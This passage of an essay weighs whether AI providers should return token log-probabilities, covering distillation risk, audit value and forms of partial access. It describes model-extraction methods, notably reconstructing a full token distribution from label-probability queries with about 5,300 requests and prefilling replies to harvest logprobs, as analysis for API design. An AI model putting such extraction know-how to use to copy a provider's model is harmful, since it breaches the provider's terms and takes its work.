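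How well a finding applies to other models probably depends on its cause. The arithmetic that connects logits to probabilities is the same in every model of this kind, but a preference for the first option on a list or a tendency toward overconfidence comes from training and can differ even between two models from the same company. The bigger difference may be between answering immediately and reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues say it is still unknown whether reasoning first would make the choices more consistent, and most of the strongest models now do so by default.

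### Who benefits and who takes the risk

Providers have a reasonable case for withholding logprobs. Only some customers use them, and the provider alone is harmed if a competitor trains on them. The O'Reilly essay argues for much more access but acknowledges that distillation is a serious concern and that most developers want a simple API. It proposes a separate, more advanced endpoint for those who need more control.

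Audits give providers even less incentive to return logprobs, because the benefits go to customers and the public. Logprobs let outsiders flag every unexplained shift, including harmless maintenance, and the provider then has to answer questions about it. A provider that returns only text mostly avoids such questions. This gives customers good reason to ask for logprobs, but it also explains why few providers would volunteer them.

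The case for withholding is weakest for companies that host open-weight models, where auditors also have the most to gain.

### Partial access

Providers could also offer something between 20 logprobs per token and none.

| Form of access | Uses that survive | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Five alternatives per token | Choosing between a few labels, tracking changes | Useful training data for a copy |
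| Logprobs rounded to one decimal place | Classification, most research | Nearly as much training data |
| Probabilities for a list of labels | Classification, research with fixed options | The whole distribution, if users can pick any labels |
| A score computed by the provider | Classification | Scores for training a rival classifier |
| Full access for vetted researchers | Research | Whatever a vetted user passes on |

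Some APIs return only a few alternatives. Wasson and colleagues got five from GPT-5.2, and the two labels held 99.99% of the probability. Some of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked also returned five.

A provider could go further and return logprobs only for the first token of each reply. That would be enough for a one-word classification or the "x" test, but a copier would get logprobs for only one token of a 1,000-token reply. The copier could try to get around this by supplying the first half of a reply and asking for the next token, but according to O'Reilly, Anthropic's API stopped allowing users to supply the start of a reply beginning with Claude 4.6.

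If a provider rounds logprobs to one decimal place, a probability of 0.70 comes back as 0.67. The error for probabilities of this size is typically about 0.02, and matching that accuracy by sampling would take roughly 500 runs. Like added noise, rounding would help to hide how the model stores its numbers but would barely slow down someone trying to copy the model. It would interfere most with detecting changes to the model, since a logprob that moved from −1.02 to −1.04 would still be reported as −1.0.

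With **a fixed list of labels**, the developer supplies the options and the API returns a probability for each. If the API rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, it should also return the total probability of answers outside the list. Rescaling turns probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 into 75% and 25%, which looks confident even if the model's most likely answer was "Neither".

This option can reveal the whole distribution if users may submit any 20 tokens as labels. A user could keep one token the same in every request and change the other 19. The shared token puts all the results on one scale, so about 5,300 requests would cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. To prevent this, the provider would have to limit which labels users can submit, or how many requests they can make about the same text.

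Among existing products, OpenAI's Decisions API comes closest to offering a score from the provider. Its reply includes a probability, but only for questions about whether a condition is true. OpenAI's *Shared*, a page of its API reference, lists several "Decision" objects that describe the text, images and data a developer sends in.

Each request can contain up to 400 questions, so a developer with five categories could ask a yes-or-no question about each and get five probabilities, though they might not add up to 100%. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna*, the file-storage company Box uses the API to route business documents and sends the less certain cases to human reviewers. Many developers wanted logprobs for this purpose. But the scores come from GPT-6 Luna, so researchers can't learn anything about GPT-6 Astra from them.

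OpenAI also added moderation scores to its main APIs in June 2026, for both the user's input and the model's reply. These scores suit a provider well because the provider decides what they measure.

OpenAI already restricts some models, including a biology model for life-science research and cybersecurity models for authorised testing, to approved organisations. It could offer token probabilities to vetted researchers on similar terms, with contracts and usage limits. OpenAI permitted Carlini and colleagues to extract model widths, which shows that such arrangements can work for a single project.

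Vetting users works better for research than for audits. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and answer them with the genuine model while giving everyone else a cheaper one. If auditors have to register first, the provider can identify them without recognising their questions.
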